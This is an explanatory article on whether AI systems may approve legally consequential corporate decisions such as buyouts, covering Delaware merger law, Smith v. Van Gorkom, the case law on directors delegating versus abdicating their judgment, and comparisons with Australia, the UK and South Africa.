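# Should AI systems be allowed to decide legally consequential corporate matters such as buyout approvals?

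## How a buyout is approved and where an AI system could enter

A buyout offer is a proposal to acquire all of a company, or all the shares the bidder does not already own. The company's directors must judge whether the offer serves the shareholders, and the law holds them accountable for that judgment. A court may later examine what they knew, what they asked and whose interests they had in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the reading and calculation behind such a decision. Existing law determines whether an AI system may also make the decision in the directors' place, but whether it should is a separate question.

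Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware. A majority of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are incorporated there, and other jurisdictions widely follow its rules on directors' duties, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a reference note for lawyers. Shareholders of a Delaware company elect its directors, can sell their shares, and vote on a few fundamental transactions, such as mergers. The board manages the company, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being.

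### From the offer to the vote

A buyout usually takes the legal form of a merger. The company for sale, called the target, merges with the buyer or with a subsidiary set up for the purpose. The target's shares cease to exist, and their holders receive cash or sometimes shares in the buyer. Only the board can commit the company to a merger agreement, so the board controls the process. According to H2O's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, part of an open online casebook, this makes it misleading to call shareholders the owners of the company.

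A bidder typically writes to the chair or the chief executive, names a price per share, explains how it will pay and on what conditions, and often sets a deadline. The board normally hires lawyers and an investment bank, and may then refuse, ask for more, look for rival bidders or open talks. A bidder that expects the board to refuse can instead make a tender offer, which invites shareholders to sell to it directly.

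The directors must also identify which of them have a stake in the outcome. If the bidder already controls the company, or if the company's managers belong to the bidding group, some directors sit on both sides of the deal. The board then usually forms a special committee of directors without a stake in the deal to negotiate and decide on its behalf. In Delaware, a committee with the right mandate can reject an offer outright, but section 141 bars it from giving final approval to anything that must go to the shareholders, so the full board still has to approve the merger agreement. When a controlling shareholder takes a listed company private, federal Rule 13e-3 requires additional disclosures, and Wachtell Lipton's *2024 Going Private Guide* (2025) advises bidders and boards to plan carefully at every stage.

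The bank estimates what the company is worth, usually as a range, from forecasts of its cash flow and from the prices of comparable companies and deals. If the offer looks adequate against that range, the bank normally issues a fairness opinion, a written statement that the price is fair from a financial point of view. A price can be fair in this sense even if another bidder would pay more. The bank also does not decide whether to sell the company.

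Besides the price, the two sides negotiate whether the target may seek other bids, whether it may show rival bidders its confidential figures, and how much it must pay to leave the deal. If these terms are restrictive enough, a higher offer may never appear. Once the parties have agreed on a text, the board votes on it. The Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires the directors to adopt a resolution approving the agreement, and the dispute over AI concerns that decision.

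The company then calls a shareholders' meeting and sends out a proxy statement, the document that describes the deal and the board's reasons for it. In a listed company, several months pass between signing and completion, during which other buyers can come forward. Approval takes a majority of the outstanding shares, so not voting a share has the same effect as voting against the deal. Shareholders who think the board failed them can sue to stop the merger before it closes or for damages afterwards.

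### What directors owe and how closely courts look

Anyone who manages another person's property owes that person a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act carefully and in that person's interest. For directors, it has two parts. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding, which includes learning the terms of a sale before approving it. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders before themselves, so a director who steers a sale to a bidder in return for a job has a problem of loyalty even if he or she studied the contract closely.

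Delaware courts apply what Practical Law says they call twice-testing. They check whether the company followed the technical rules in the statute, its charter and its by-laws, and then whether the directors used their lawful powers in keeping with their fiduciary duties. A board could therefore follow every technical rule when it hands work to an AI system and still lose in court over how it did so.

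Delaware judges also distinguish what directors ought to do from how closely a court will review what they did. The Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, stated this distinction in the 2013 Trados case, excerpted in H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. The duties of care and loyalty apply in every deal, but courts apply one of three levels of review depending on the circumstances.

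The most lenient standard of review is the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that an informed, good-faith, disinterested board decision should stand. A shareholder who challenges the decision has to overcome that presumption, and if the shareholder fails, the judge does not consider whether the price was right. The court examines the process, specifically whether independent directors informed themselves before acting and then acted rationally, according to Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule*.

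Enhanced scrutiny applies when a board sells control of the company, as in an ordinary cash buyout, or defends against a hostile bid. In either case, the directors must justify their actions. In a sale of control, they must show that they were adequately informed and acted reasonably to get shareholders the best value available. The judge examines the substance of what they did but does not require a perfect decision. *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law* (Thompson, 2025) traces this middle level of review to the Unocal and Revlon cases, two of half a dozen rulings that remade Delaware's takeover law over 34 months in the 1980s.

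Entire fairness is the strictest court review of a conflicted deal, covering both the process and the price. In the leading case, Weinberger v. UOP (1983), Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and used a merger to force out the remaining shareholders for cash. Signal and the directors it had named effectively set the price. A controlling shareholder in that position starts with the burden of proving that it dealt fairly and paid a fair price.

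In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed the reach of entire fairness. Many observers saw the change as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of moving their incorporation elsewhere, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Section 144 of the Delaware Code now gives deals with a controlling shareholder a safe harbour, so courts cannot block a qualifying deal or award damages over it for breach of fiduciary duty. A deal can qualify in two main ways. A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to negotiate and reject the deal, can approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. Alternatively, the parties can make the deal conditional on approval by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A going-private deal needs both protections unless it is shown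 to be fair. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy in February 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*.

### Smith v. Van Gorkom

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known ruling on how much directors must know before they sell a company. Nobody accused the directors of fraud or self-dealing, so the case isolates the duty of care.

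Trans Union was a holding company that earned most of its money by leasing railcars, and it had more tax credits than it could use. In the late summer of 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was approaching the retirement age of 65, began to consider a sale. His finance staff had run rough numbers on a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the purchase price and repays the debt from the company's own cash flow. They found that $50 a share would be very easy to finance and $60 very difficult, but they had not tried to value the company. Van Gorkom chose $55 and had the company's controller check how much of the debt a buyer could pay off within five years at that price. On 13 September he took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

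The shares closed at $37.25 on Friday 19 September, based on the court's statement that an option price of $38 was 75 cents above that day's close. Elsewhere, the opinion gives the market price as $38. The premium was large at either price, between 45% and 48%. By the court's account, Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening.

Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday and told only one other director what it was about. Nine of the ten directors attended. They were experienced. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth was a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. Van Gorkom did not invite the company's investment bank. He spoke for twenty minutes, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. After about two hours the board approved the deal. That evening Van Gorkom signed the agreement, which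 neither he nor any other director had read, at a formal event he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

The directors' failure to ask questions counted heavily against them. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told the meeting that $55 was at the low end of what he considered a fair price. No director asked him why, or asked to see his study, which tested whether a buyer could finance a given price but did not value the company. Nor did anyone ask whether his department could prepare a proper valuation in the 36 hours left before the deadline. The board also took Van Gorkom's word that the price was fair, and so never learned that he himself had suggested it to Pritzker.

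The trial court ruled for the directors. The Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two and found gross negligence, the threshold for a breach of the duty of care in Delaware. The size of the premium was not a sufficient defence, because board members themselves believed that the market undervalued the shares and so could not use the market price to judge what the whole company was worth. The judges also rejected the reliance defence, which protects directors who rely in good faith on qualified advisers and employees. The defence required "good faith, not blind, reliance", and the judges found no report on which anyone could have relied, since Van Gorkom had described an agreement he had not read and Romans had made no valuation.

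The judges did not require a fairness opinion or an outside valuation, and they accepted that a company's own staff may often be better placed to do that work. They also rejected the argument that the shareholders had cured the problem by approving the merger. Holders of 69.9% of the shares had voted for it in February 1981, but the board had not told them all the material facts, and in any case directors may not leave the decision on a merger to the shareholders alone.

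The ruling does not depend on whether $55 was a bad price, and the evidence on that is mixed. Robert Pritzker, Jay's brother and co-owner of the buyer, defended the price years later at a panel published as *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001). He pointed out that Salomon Brothers, the company's investment bank, had searched for months for a higher bid and found none. He also said that Van Gorkom, not the Pritzker family, had set the one-week timetable, which contradicts the court's account, and that he had heard of a consultants' study putting the value at $55. He had an obvious interest in defending the price and had not been present when Van Gorkom picked it. The search was also a weaker test of the price than he made it sound. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the amended merger agreement greatly limited Trans Union's freedom to negotiate a better deal, and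 one serious suitor, a General Electric subsidiary, would not bid unless Trans Union first cancelled that agreement.

The parties settled for $23.5 million before any court had set the damages. According to *Outside Director Liability* (2006), a study in the Stanford Law Review, the directors' insurance covered $10 million. The Pritzkers paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity, a tenth of his share of the excess. Van Gorkom made the payment for several colleagues who would have struggled to afford it.

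Critics attacked the decision at once, and the Delaware legislature soon let companies adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such clauses are now standard. According to H2O, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today even without one. *Outside Director Liability* identifies twelve direct shareholder suits against outside directors that went to judgment between 1980 and 2005, and Van Gorkom was the only one in which the directors paid anything themselves. The case therefore matters more for its description of what an informed decision requires than for the risk that directors will have to pay damages themselves.

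### Three degrees of AI involvement

An AI system could do useful work at almost every step of a buyout without changing who makes the decision. It could build the valuation, compare the draft agreement with hundreds of earlier ones, look for rival bidders and draft the proxy statement. The disagreement is about the board's decision to accept or refuse the offer, in which AI could be involved to three different degrees. The Trans Union weekend can illustrate each of them.

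Suppose the board had used an AI adviser, a system that informs the directors but leaves the decision to them. On Saturday morning the system analyzes the draft agreement and flags that Trans Union may not solicit other bids and must sell Pritzker a million new shares at $38. It estimates the company's value from its cash flow and shows that the $55 figure came from a calculation about repaying debt. The directors question the system and Van Gorkom, then vote. Most of what the court found missing that afternoon was information, which a capable system might well have supplied within the 36 hours, but it could not have made the directors willing to ask questions.

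An AI decider is a system whose output is the decision. In one version, the directors keep a veto. For example, the system accepts the offer on Saturday, and the acceptance takes effect on Sunday evening unless the board stops it. If the directors do nothing, the company is sold, whereas with an adviser there would be no sale because the board would not have passed a resolution. How effective the veto is depends on whether the directors have the time, information and confidence to overrule a system that has probably processed more of the file than they have.

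In the other version, the AI system decides alone. Directors or shareholders may have set its objective and perhaps a minimum price beforehand, but no person can reverse its decision on an offer. People exercise judgment only when they design and instruct the system, before anyone knows who the bidder is or what it will pay.

These boundaries would be less clear in a boardroom than they are on paper. If directors approve whatever the system recommends after five minutes' discussion, the system is formally an adviser but is close to making the decision itself. Trans Union's board deferred to its chief executive in much the same way. Whatever a company calls its arrangement, a court would want to know what the directors understood, what they could have changed, and whether they ever disagreed with the output.

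One position is that a human must decide, because the law gives the decision to directors, who are people and answer for it. Another is that AI may advise, and perhaps should, as long as the directors test its output and decide for themselves. A third is that the law should allow AI to decide, with or without a human veto, at least where a system would judge offers better or more impartially than a board. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, a lawyer may read current Delaware law as requiring a human decision and still think the legislature should change it.

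## The view that the law requires a human decision

Delaware law supports an argument against letting AI systems approve mergers. A merger needs a resolution of the target's board, and every board member must be a human being. The board may delegate its powers only to the persons or committees that the law allows, and it may not delegate the approval of a merger even to a committee. An AI system is neither a person nor a committee of directors, so it cannot approve a merger. These premises come from Delaware's General Corporation Law and from more than seventy years of cases about boards that gave their decisions to others.

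### The statute

Section 251(b) also requires the board's resolution to declare the merger agreement's "advisability", so the directors must state that the deal is advisable as well as approve its text. Section 141(a), the general provision on management, is looser because it allows a company to be run "by or under the direction of" its board. Directors can therefore leave pricing, hiring or the investment of spare cash to officers, who can leave much of that work to software. Section 251(b) names only the board and has no equivalent of "under the direction of", so the argument that the law requires a human decision is much stronger for a buyout than for most other company decisions.

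The requirement that directors be natural persons rules out the most direct alternative, giving the AI system a seat on the board. Else and Pileggi, in *Corporate Directors Must Consider Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Effective Corporate Governance*, conclude that a Delaware company could not do so, and that a board that relied solely on AI for its decisions would be making a prohibited delegation. The requirement also excludes companies and trusts, so it is not specific to machines.

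The third premise is that section 141(c) bars board committees from approving a merger or recommending one to the shareholders. If a committee of directors, who owe fiduciary duties, cannot do this on behalf of the full board, it is hard to see how a computer program could.

The final premise, that an AI system is not a person, holds for now because Delaware has not given AI systems legal personality. It would become false only if the law changed, as it would under the draft bill for an AI-managed company.

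The 2025 safe harbours for conflicted deals do not protect a company that skips the board's decision. Under section 144(d)(6), a shareholder can still seek an injunction or similar relief on the ground that the company did not follow the statute's approval procedures. A shareholder could bring that challenge against a going-private deal approved by an AI system even if the price was fair and the disinterested shareholders had voted for it.

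### When delegation becomes abdication

Boards delegate all the time, and the law could not sensibly forbid it. A board delegates when it gives someone else a task or power while remaining responsible for it. It abdicates when it gives away a decision that the law reserves to the board. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery gives the fullest recent account of the difference in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), working through some twenty earlier cases. In several of them, the board handed a decision to an outside expert with no apparent stake in the result, which makes those cases useful comparisons for AI.

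The test comes from Abercrombie v. Davies (1956). Six shareholders could together choose eight directors, a majority of the board, and wanted them to vote as a block. The shareholders appointed eight agents. If seven agents agreed, all eight directors were to vote that way, and if seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. Chancellor Seitz held the arrangement invalid because it largely relieved the directors of their duty to decide management questions for themselves. One of the shareholders, Ralph Davies, was also a director and had bound himself to vote as instructed, which the Chancellor called clearly illegal. A director who promised to vote however an AI system recommended would be in much the same position as Davies. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on a different ground, but it has endorsed the test several times.

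Two cases about appraisers are closer to the present question. In Field v. Carlisle (1949), a board agreed to issue shares in exchange for another party's shares and let an appraiser set the exchange ratio within upper and lower limits. In Jackson v. Turnbull (1994), a board approved a merger that paid shareholders a fixed minimum in cash, with an appraisal to determine whether they should get more. The courts ruled against both boards. Seitz objected in Field that the directors had bound the company before they saw the appraisal. The appraiser's expertise and independence did not cure that defect, so an AI system's accuracy or impartiality presumably would not either.

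Setting a minimum price does not make a delegation valid either. In Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land (1969), the board authorized the president and the secretary to decide whether and on what terms to sell all the company's assets, provided they got more than a set amount. The court held the delegation invalid because the two officers' view of what was best for the company might differ from the board's. The Trans Union board would have made the same kind of delegation if it had told an AI system to accept any offer above $50 and had bound itself to the result.

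A defender of such an instruction might answer that the directors did decide, only earlier. They chose the system, the objective and the floor, and the system then applied their judgment to the facts. A lawyer made a similar argument in the Chapin case (1979), saying that the trustees of a non-profit corporation had exercised their power by agreeing in advance who would succeed each of them. The court rejected the argument and held that directors may not delegate duties central to managing the corporation. Directors who decide early also do not yet know the bidder, the financing or what else is on offer, which are most of what a board has to weigh.

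Delaware courts have been especially reluctant to let boards give up their judgment over a sale of the company. In Quickturn (1998), a board facing a hostile bid adopted a defence that no newly elected board could remove for six months if doing so would help the bidder. Although the restriction was temporary and limited only one power, the Delaware Supreme Court struck it down because that power concerned "negotiating a possible sale of the corporation". In ACE v. Capital Re (1999), a merger agreement barred the target's directors from talking to rival bidders unless their lawyer advised that their duties required it. The Court of Chancery thought the clause was probably invalid because it replaced the board's judgment with the lawyer's. An AI system that had authority to decide when directors could talk to rival bidders would raise the same problem, even if it did not choose the winning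 bid.

Boards won other cases. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim that the board of DSC Communications, a telecommunications company, had given up its authority in its contract with the chief executive, James Donald. The contract made Donald responsible for general management. It also let him treat himself as dismissed, and collect as much as $20 million, if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. The court reasoned that every business decision rules out others, so a company that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles. A board can make an expensive commitment without abdicating its role, so long as it can still change course.

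In an extreme case, the cost of using a power can matter to whether a board has abdicated it. The Chancery judge in Grimes accepted that a board must not abdicate "either formally or effectively". In Politan v. Masimo (2023), the court let a claim proceed where replacing two directors could have triggered a payment of up to $1 billion to the chief executive. By analogy, a board that could overrule its AI system only by paying the supplier a ruinous fee might have effectively abdicated, even if it kept the formal power.

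Lawyers often quote Canal Capital v. French (1992) against delegation to AI. Else and Pileggi, for example, cite its statement that directors may not delegate duties "at the heart" of management. But the court rejected the challenge in that case because the board, which had hired a firm to manage the company's investments, could cancel the contract at any time. The case is therefore good authority for letting an AI system run an investment portfolio if the board can take back control at any time. It is less useful for a buyout, because dismissing the system does not release the company from a merger agreement the system has already committed it to. Laster notes that Van Gorkom itself denied directors any general right to walk away from a merger agreement they came to regret.

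The rulings vary somewhat. In *Adams v. Clearance Corporation* (1955), a dispute over shares placed in a voting trust, a Chancery judge remarked that the old maxim against delegation had "lost its force" under the management problems of big business and government. In *Emerald Partners v. Berlin* (2001), the court found no abdication when a financial adviser recommended the exchange ratio in a merger and the directors made the decision. The results are fairly consistent if the test is whether the directors could still reject a proposed answer after seeing it.

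Moelis shows how strict the rule can be and how easily its effects can change. Ken Moelis, who founded the investment bank of the same name, had a contract requiring the board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action, covering nearly everything a board does. Laster held in February 2024 that the consent rights violated section 141(a). Calling them vetoes would not have made them valid, because "the power to review is the power to decide". On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the pension fund that sued had waited too long (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The justices did not decide whether the consent rights broke the law (Baker Donelson, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*), so the older cases on which Laster relied still stand.

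The justices let delay defeat the claim because they classed the contract as voidable, meaning it operates until someone successfully challenges it, whereas a void contract never has any effect. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* explains that the distinction depends on whether the company could have reached the same result by a proper route. Moelis could have had his vetoes through the company's charter. Whether a contract that gave decisions to an AI system would be void or voidable therefore depends on whether a charter could lawfully do the same.

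### What the directors must have in front of them

A board could vote for a merger and still not have approved it in the sense the statute requires. That was the allegation after Microsoft bought the video game company Activision Blizzard. According to Morris James (2024), Activision's directors had approved a draft merger agreement that lacked the amount shareholders would receive, the charter of the surviving company, and the disclosure letter, to which the draft referred 45 times. The parties had also not settled what dividends Activision could pay while the deal was pending, and the board left that point to a committee.

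A Swedish pension fund, Sjunde AP-Fonden, sued. According to A&O Shearman's *Market Check* (2024), Chancellor McCormick refused to dismiss the case in February 2024, finding it reasonably conceivable that the directors had violated section 251(b), the rule on notice to shareholders in section 251(c) and the limits on committees in section 141(c)(2). This was a ruling on the pleadings, not a final finding against the board. The central holding, quoted in Cadwalader's *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc*, is that a board must at bare minimum approve "an essentially complete version of the merger agreement". The Chancellor regarded this as only ordinary diligence, but it alarmed many deal lawyers because boards had routinely approved incomplete drafts.

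The legislature responded within months with Section 147 of the Delaware Code, which allows a board to approve an agreement in final or "substantially final" form. The bill's official synopsis explained that a document is substantially final if all its material terms appear in it or if the board can determine them from other material it has or knows about. The section also lets a board that has already acted ratify the agreement later, before the filing with the state takes effect.

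These changes helped boards that work from unfinished drafts, but they would do little to let an AI system decide. If directors resolve to accept whatever agreement the system negotiates, they have no substantially final document to approve. The power to ratify under section 147 also presupposes that the board has already acted. Directors could read and approve an agreement that a system had negotiated, but then they would be making the decision.

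A deal can survive a defective approval. In July 2024 the Chancellor retroactively validated the Activision merger under another section of the statute, according to Kessler Topaz's *Activision Blizzard, Inc*. But in October 2025 she largely refused to dismiss the remaining claims about how the board had run the sale, according to Morris James (2026). As in the twice-testing described earlier, curing the technical fault did not settle whether the directors had behaved properly.

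### Australia, the UK and South Africa

Australian law reaches a similar result through section 201B of the Corporations Act, which allows only an individual aged at least 18 to be a director. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examined the law in a May 2026 lecture, published as *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell 2026). Several organizations have announced AI directors or something similar. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed an algorithm named Vital to its board, but Vital could only observe, not vote. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales presented a chatbot called Alice Ing as an adviser to its board. Bell suggests that these announcements may have been exaggerated or meant to attract attention, and none of them shows that a machine can lawfully be a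 director.

Bell also considers whether an AI system could be a shadow director, meaning a person who has not been appointed as a director but whose wishes the board habitually follows. Australian law imposes directors' duties on such people so that they cannot control a company without being responsible for it. A company can be a shadow director because it is a legal person, but an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be one. Bell acknowledges that this is awkward, because the rule is meant to cover real influence over a company and an AI system might have a lot of it. But a court could hold nobody responsible, except perhaps the supplier or the business that used the system.

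Australia gives directors more freedom to delegate than Delaware does. Unless the company's constitution provides otherwise, section 198D allows directors to delegate any of their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". An AI system is excluded only because it is not a person. An obvious workaround is for the board to delegate to an employee who then asks the system. Bell asks whether this would in substance be a delegation to AI but leaves the question open, as a sitting judge might later have to rule on it. Under section 190, the directors generally remain responsible for what the delegate does, unless they believed on reasonable grounds that the delegate was reliable and competent and would act in line with directors' duties. If the employee only forwards the system's output, it is unclear whose competence the directors should have examined.

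In the UK, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice, and even follow it, but they must reach their own view. The section makes exceptions for acts that the company's constitution authorizes and for agreements by which the company has properly limited its directors' future discretion. So British law too lets a company narrow what its directors decide, provided it does so openly and in advance. Australia has no direct equivalent of section 173, but Bell notes that Australian judges have long held that directors breach their duties if they blindly follow another's direction.

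South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 bars companies and other artificial legal persons from serving as directors. Section 76 requires directors to act in good faith, for a proper purpose, in the company's best interests and with reasonable care, and these duties are difficult to apply to software. Directors can satisfy the duties of care and best interests by taking reasonably diligent steps to inform themselves, dealing properly with any personal financial interest and having a rational basis for believing that the decision was right for the company. King V, the 2025 edition of the country's corporate governance code, makes the board accountable for how the organization uses technology, including AI. It is a code of practice, so its force comes mainly from stock exchange rules and from what courts come to regard as normal diligence.

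In all of these systems, the final objection to an AI decider is that it lacks legal personality or cannot hold office. Delaware adds a stricter rule for mergers, which bars the board from delegating approval even to a competent human it fully trusts.

### The board's own reasons

Directors who sell a company also have to explain themselves to its shareholders. In a US tender offer, federal rules give the target ten business days to state whether it recommends accepting or rejecting the bid, is staying neutral or cannot take a position. It must give reasons in every case. The stricter rules for going-private deals require the company to state whether it reasonably believes the deal is fair to shareholders independent of the buyer, discuss the main factors behind that belief and, where practicable, say how much weight it gave each one. It must also identify any director who dissented or abstained,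 and give the director's reasons if it knows them.

The UK's Takeover Code, which governs bids for listed companies and some others, requires the target's board to publish its opinion of the offer and the reasons for it. The board must also obtain independent advice on the financial terms and tell shareholders the substance of that advice. Because these duties are separate, a board could not meet its duty to give an opinion by repeating the adviser's. If the directors disagree, those in the minority should publish their views as well.

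In McMullin v. Beran (2000), a Delaware case on nearly this point, the directors of ARCO Chemical had recommended a sale that the company's controlling shareholder had arranged. A minority shareholder complained that the directors had given other shareholders little information beyond a banker's bare conclusion that the price was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit after a lower court dismissed it. A board that relayed an AI system's verdict to shareholders with equally little explanation would invite the same complaint.

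It is debatable how much the disclosure rules add to the case for a human decision. They allow a board to adopt someone else's reasoning, provided that it really has adopted it. An AI system might even allow a fuller explanation in one respect, because a system built to score offers could report its exact weights, whereas boards commonly tell shareholders that it was not practicable to assign weights to the factors they considered. But those weights would explain the system's score, and directors who had not thought about the offer could not truthfully present that reasoning as their own. An inaccurate account of why the board recommended a deal can be unlawful. The disclosure duties therefore give directors a strong reason to work through the decision themselves, at least while the recommendation has to come from them.

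### Openings in existing law

Delaware law leaves more room for AI decisions than the short argument suggests. Several provisions would let an AI system decide part of a deal, or let a company change who decides.

After Jackson, the legislature amended section 251(b) of the Delaware Code so that the terms of a merger can depend on facts outside the agreement, including "a determination or action by any person or body". The agreement must set out clearly how those facts affect the terms. The statute's list of such facts is not exhaustive, so they could probably include the output of a valuation model. For example, a board could approve a merger at $55 a share plus whatever a named system calculates from the company's accounts on a given date. The system would then fix part of the price, but the board would still decide whether to merge, because it would have to approve the agreement, including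 the formula, and declare it advisable. Directors who did not understand the formula would have trouble showing that they had informed themselves.

**Consents that take effect later.** Directors can act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. Section 141(f) lets each director make that consent effective up to 60 days later, including when a specified event occurs. All the directors might therefore sign consents to a finished merger agreement that take effect when an AI system reports that no better bid has come in. This is probably the closest a Delaware board can get to letting an AI system decide subject to a human veto, because any director can revoke consent before the event occurs. The directors must still have an agreement to consent to, and a single refusal blocks action by this route. The arrangement would suit a decision that the board has largely made and wants to make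 conditional, but it would not let the system choose among bidders whose terms the directors had never seen.

Section 141(a) permits a company's charter to give the board's powers and duties to another "person or persons". It does not say "natural" persons, as section 141(b) does for directors, and in Delaware statutes "person" ordinarily includes a company. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (Herrmann 1966), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a special share created by Giant Food, a supermarket company, whose holder could elect a director to break deadlocks. The court rejected the claim of unlawful delegation because any delegation came from the shareholders through the charter, not from the directors. On this reasoning, a charter might transfer the power to approve mergers to a company that runs an AI system. That company would also take on the board's duties, so a legal person would still be answerable.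 The charter would not give power to the AI system itself, and no court appears to have approved such an arrangement for a listed company.

**Agreements with shareholders.** In 2024 the legislature responded to Laster's ruling in Moelis with section 122(18), which lets a company make governance agreements like the one in that case with its shareholders. According to Baker Donelson, the terms must be ones the charter could lawfully have contained. A large shareholder could use such an agreement to obtain a veto over mergers, then let an AI system decide how to use it. The system could block a sale but not approve one, because section 251(b) would still require the board's resolution.

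The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, arrange most of its internal affairs by contract. Delaware's LLC statute lets that contract restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, but the contract cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a basic obligation not to defeat what the parties evidently agreed. An LLC's owners could therefore require its manager to accept any offer that a particular AI system approves, and could free the manager from any duty to reconsider. This is the broadest of the legal routes to AI decisions, and a business could use it today. However, the manager must still be a person, and the investors must have accepted these terms.

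Most large listed targets are corporations, and a corporation cannot easily switch to the looser rules for LLCs. Converting to an LLC normally requires both board and shareholder approval. Section 251(g) lets a corporation place itself under a new holding company without a shareholder vote, and the operating business may become an LLC in the process. If it does, the LLC must have a governing body of "individuals" who owe the same fiduciary duties as corporate directors. The legislature evidently foresaw that boards might use this route to escape their duties.

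### From what the law is to what it should be

The non-delegation argument correctly describes current Delaware law on ordinary corporations. The directors of a listed target have to approve the merger agreement themselves, and a company that let an AI system do it would risk an injunction. The argument does not show that the law should stay this way, and history suggests the rule may not be permanent. When judges have found a common business practice incompatible with the statute, Delaware has tended to change the statute. After Field, the legislature allowed boards to tie the price of newly issued shares to outside facts, and after Jackson it did the same for the terms of mergers. It amended the statute in response to Moelis and Activision in the same year that the Court of Chancery decided them.

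Those amendments widened what a board may leave open, or whom it may consult or bind itself to, but they all kept the requirement that directors approve the merger by resolution. This could reflect a settled policy. It could equally mean that deal lawyers, who draft most of the amendments, never had a reason to ask for its removal, since no credible substitute for a board existed.

Courts have given two justifications that do not depend on the wording of the statute. One, stated in ACE, is that a sale is the moment "when the board's own judgment is most important". This assumes that the board's judgment is better than the available alternative, a factual claim that could stop being true. The other is that shareholders elect particular people to exercise judgment for them, and those people have no right to pass the job to someone the shareholders did not choose. A better AI system would not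 overcome that objection, but shareholder consent might, if shareholders adopted the system through the charter with a clear understanding of what it would decide.

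## The view that AI may advise but directors must decide

Supporters of this view want AI to do much of the work behind a board's decision, so that the board can examine more, but they think directors must make the decision themselves and be able to explain it. They object to a board whose only reason for selling the company is that the AI system recommended it.

### Owning the decision

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, says the law expects directors to own their decisions, though they may take help from almost anyone and may even follow their instincts. The essay's main example is a board that plans to list its company on a stock exchange and must predict what investors will pay. Traditionally, an analyst plots the ratio of share price to book value against return on equity for similar listed companies, fits a straight line and reads off an estimate. A director can dispute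 the choice of companies or the use of a straight line.

A machine-learning model can predict a price without a theory about which facts matter. It searches a large dataset for anything that predicts the price, which might include the month of the year or the chief executive's looks. Its predictions may well be better than the analyst's, but some of the correlations will be accidental and others will fail when conditions change. Banks also use comparable companies to value buyout targets, so the same difficulty would arise in buyouts.

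Directors normally check the quality of a tool, such as a spreadsheet, and question a human expert. Langenbucher argues that neither approach works well for AI. A director can ask a banker why a factor matters and whether a fact about this particular company would change the answer. A list of a model's variables and their weights gives no causal explanation, and it does not help if the variables look sensible and the mistake is somewhere else. Langenbucher does not call for tight legal restrictions on AI, because they would deprive boards of a powerful tool.

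This argument applies better to statistical prediction models than to current language models. When asked, a language model can rerun a valuation without one of the comparable companies and identify which assumption matters most. Langenbucher anticipated this point and replied that such an exchange only looks like a conversation. That seems too strong now, but directors still cannot easily tell whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its valuation. They cannot be certain of that with a banker either, but a banker has a reputation to lose, and a shareholder's lawyer can cross-examine the banker.

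Langenbucher argues that how much directors need to understand depends on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of its core they hand to the AI system. If a model suggests a promising new antibiotic, the board can treat the chance of error as a known risk and price it. If a model picks a new board member and the directors go along despite their doubts, it is less clear that they made the decision themselves. A buyout looks more like the second case. It is a business judgment, but it depends so heavily on the estimate of the company's value that directors who did not understand the estimate would have little left to decide.

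Montagnani and Passador (2026) reach a similar position in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*. They argue that judges defer to directors because directors, even when they are wrong, have themselves made the decisions for which they answer. If an opaque system in effect makes the decision, judges lose that reason to defer. The business judgment rule would then risk protecting "not discretion, but abdication", so they consider deference defensible only where AI tools inform human judgment and do not replace it.

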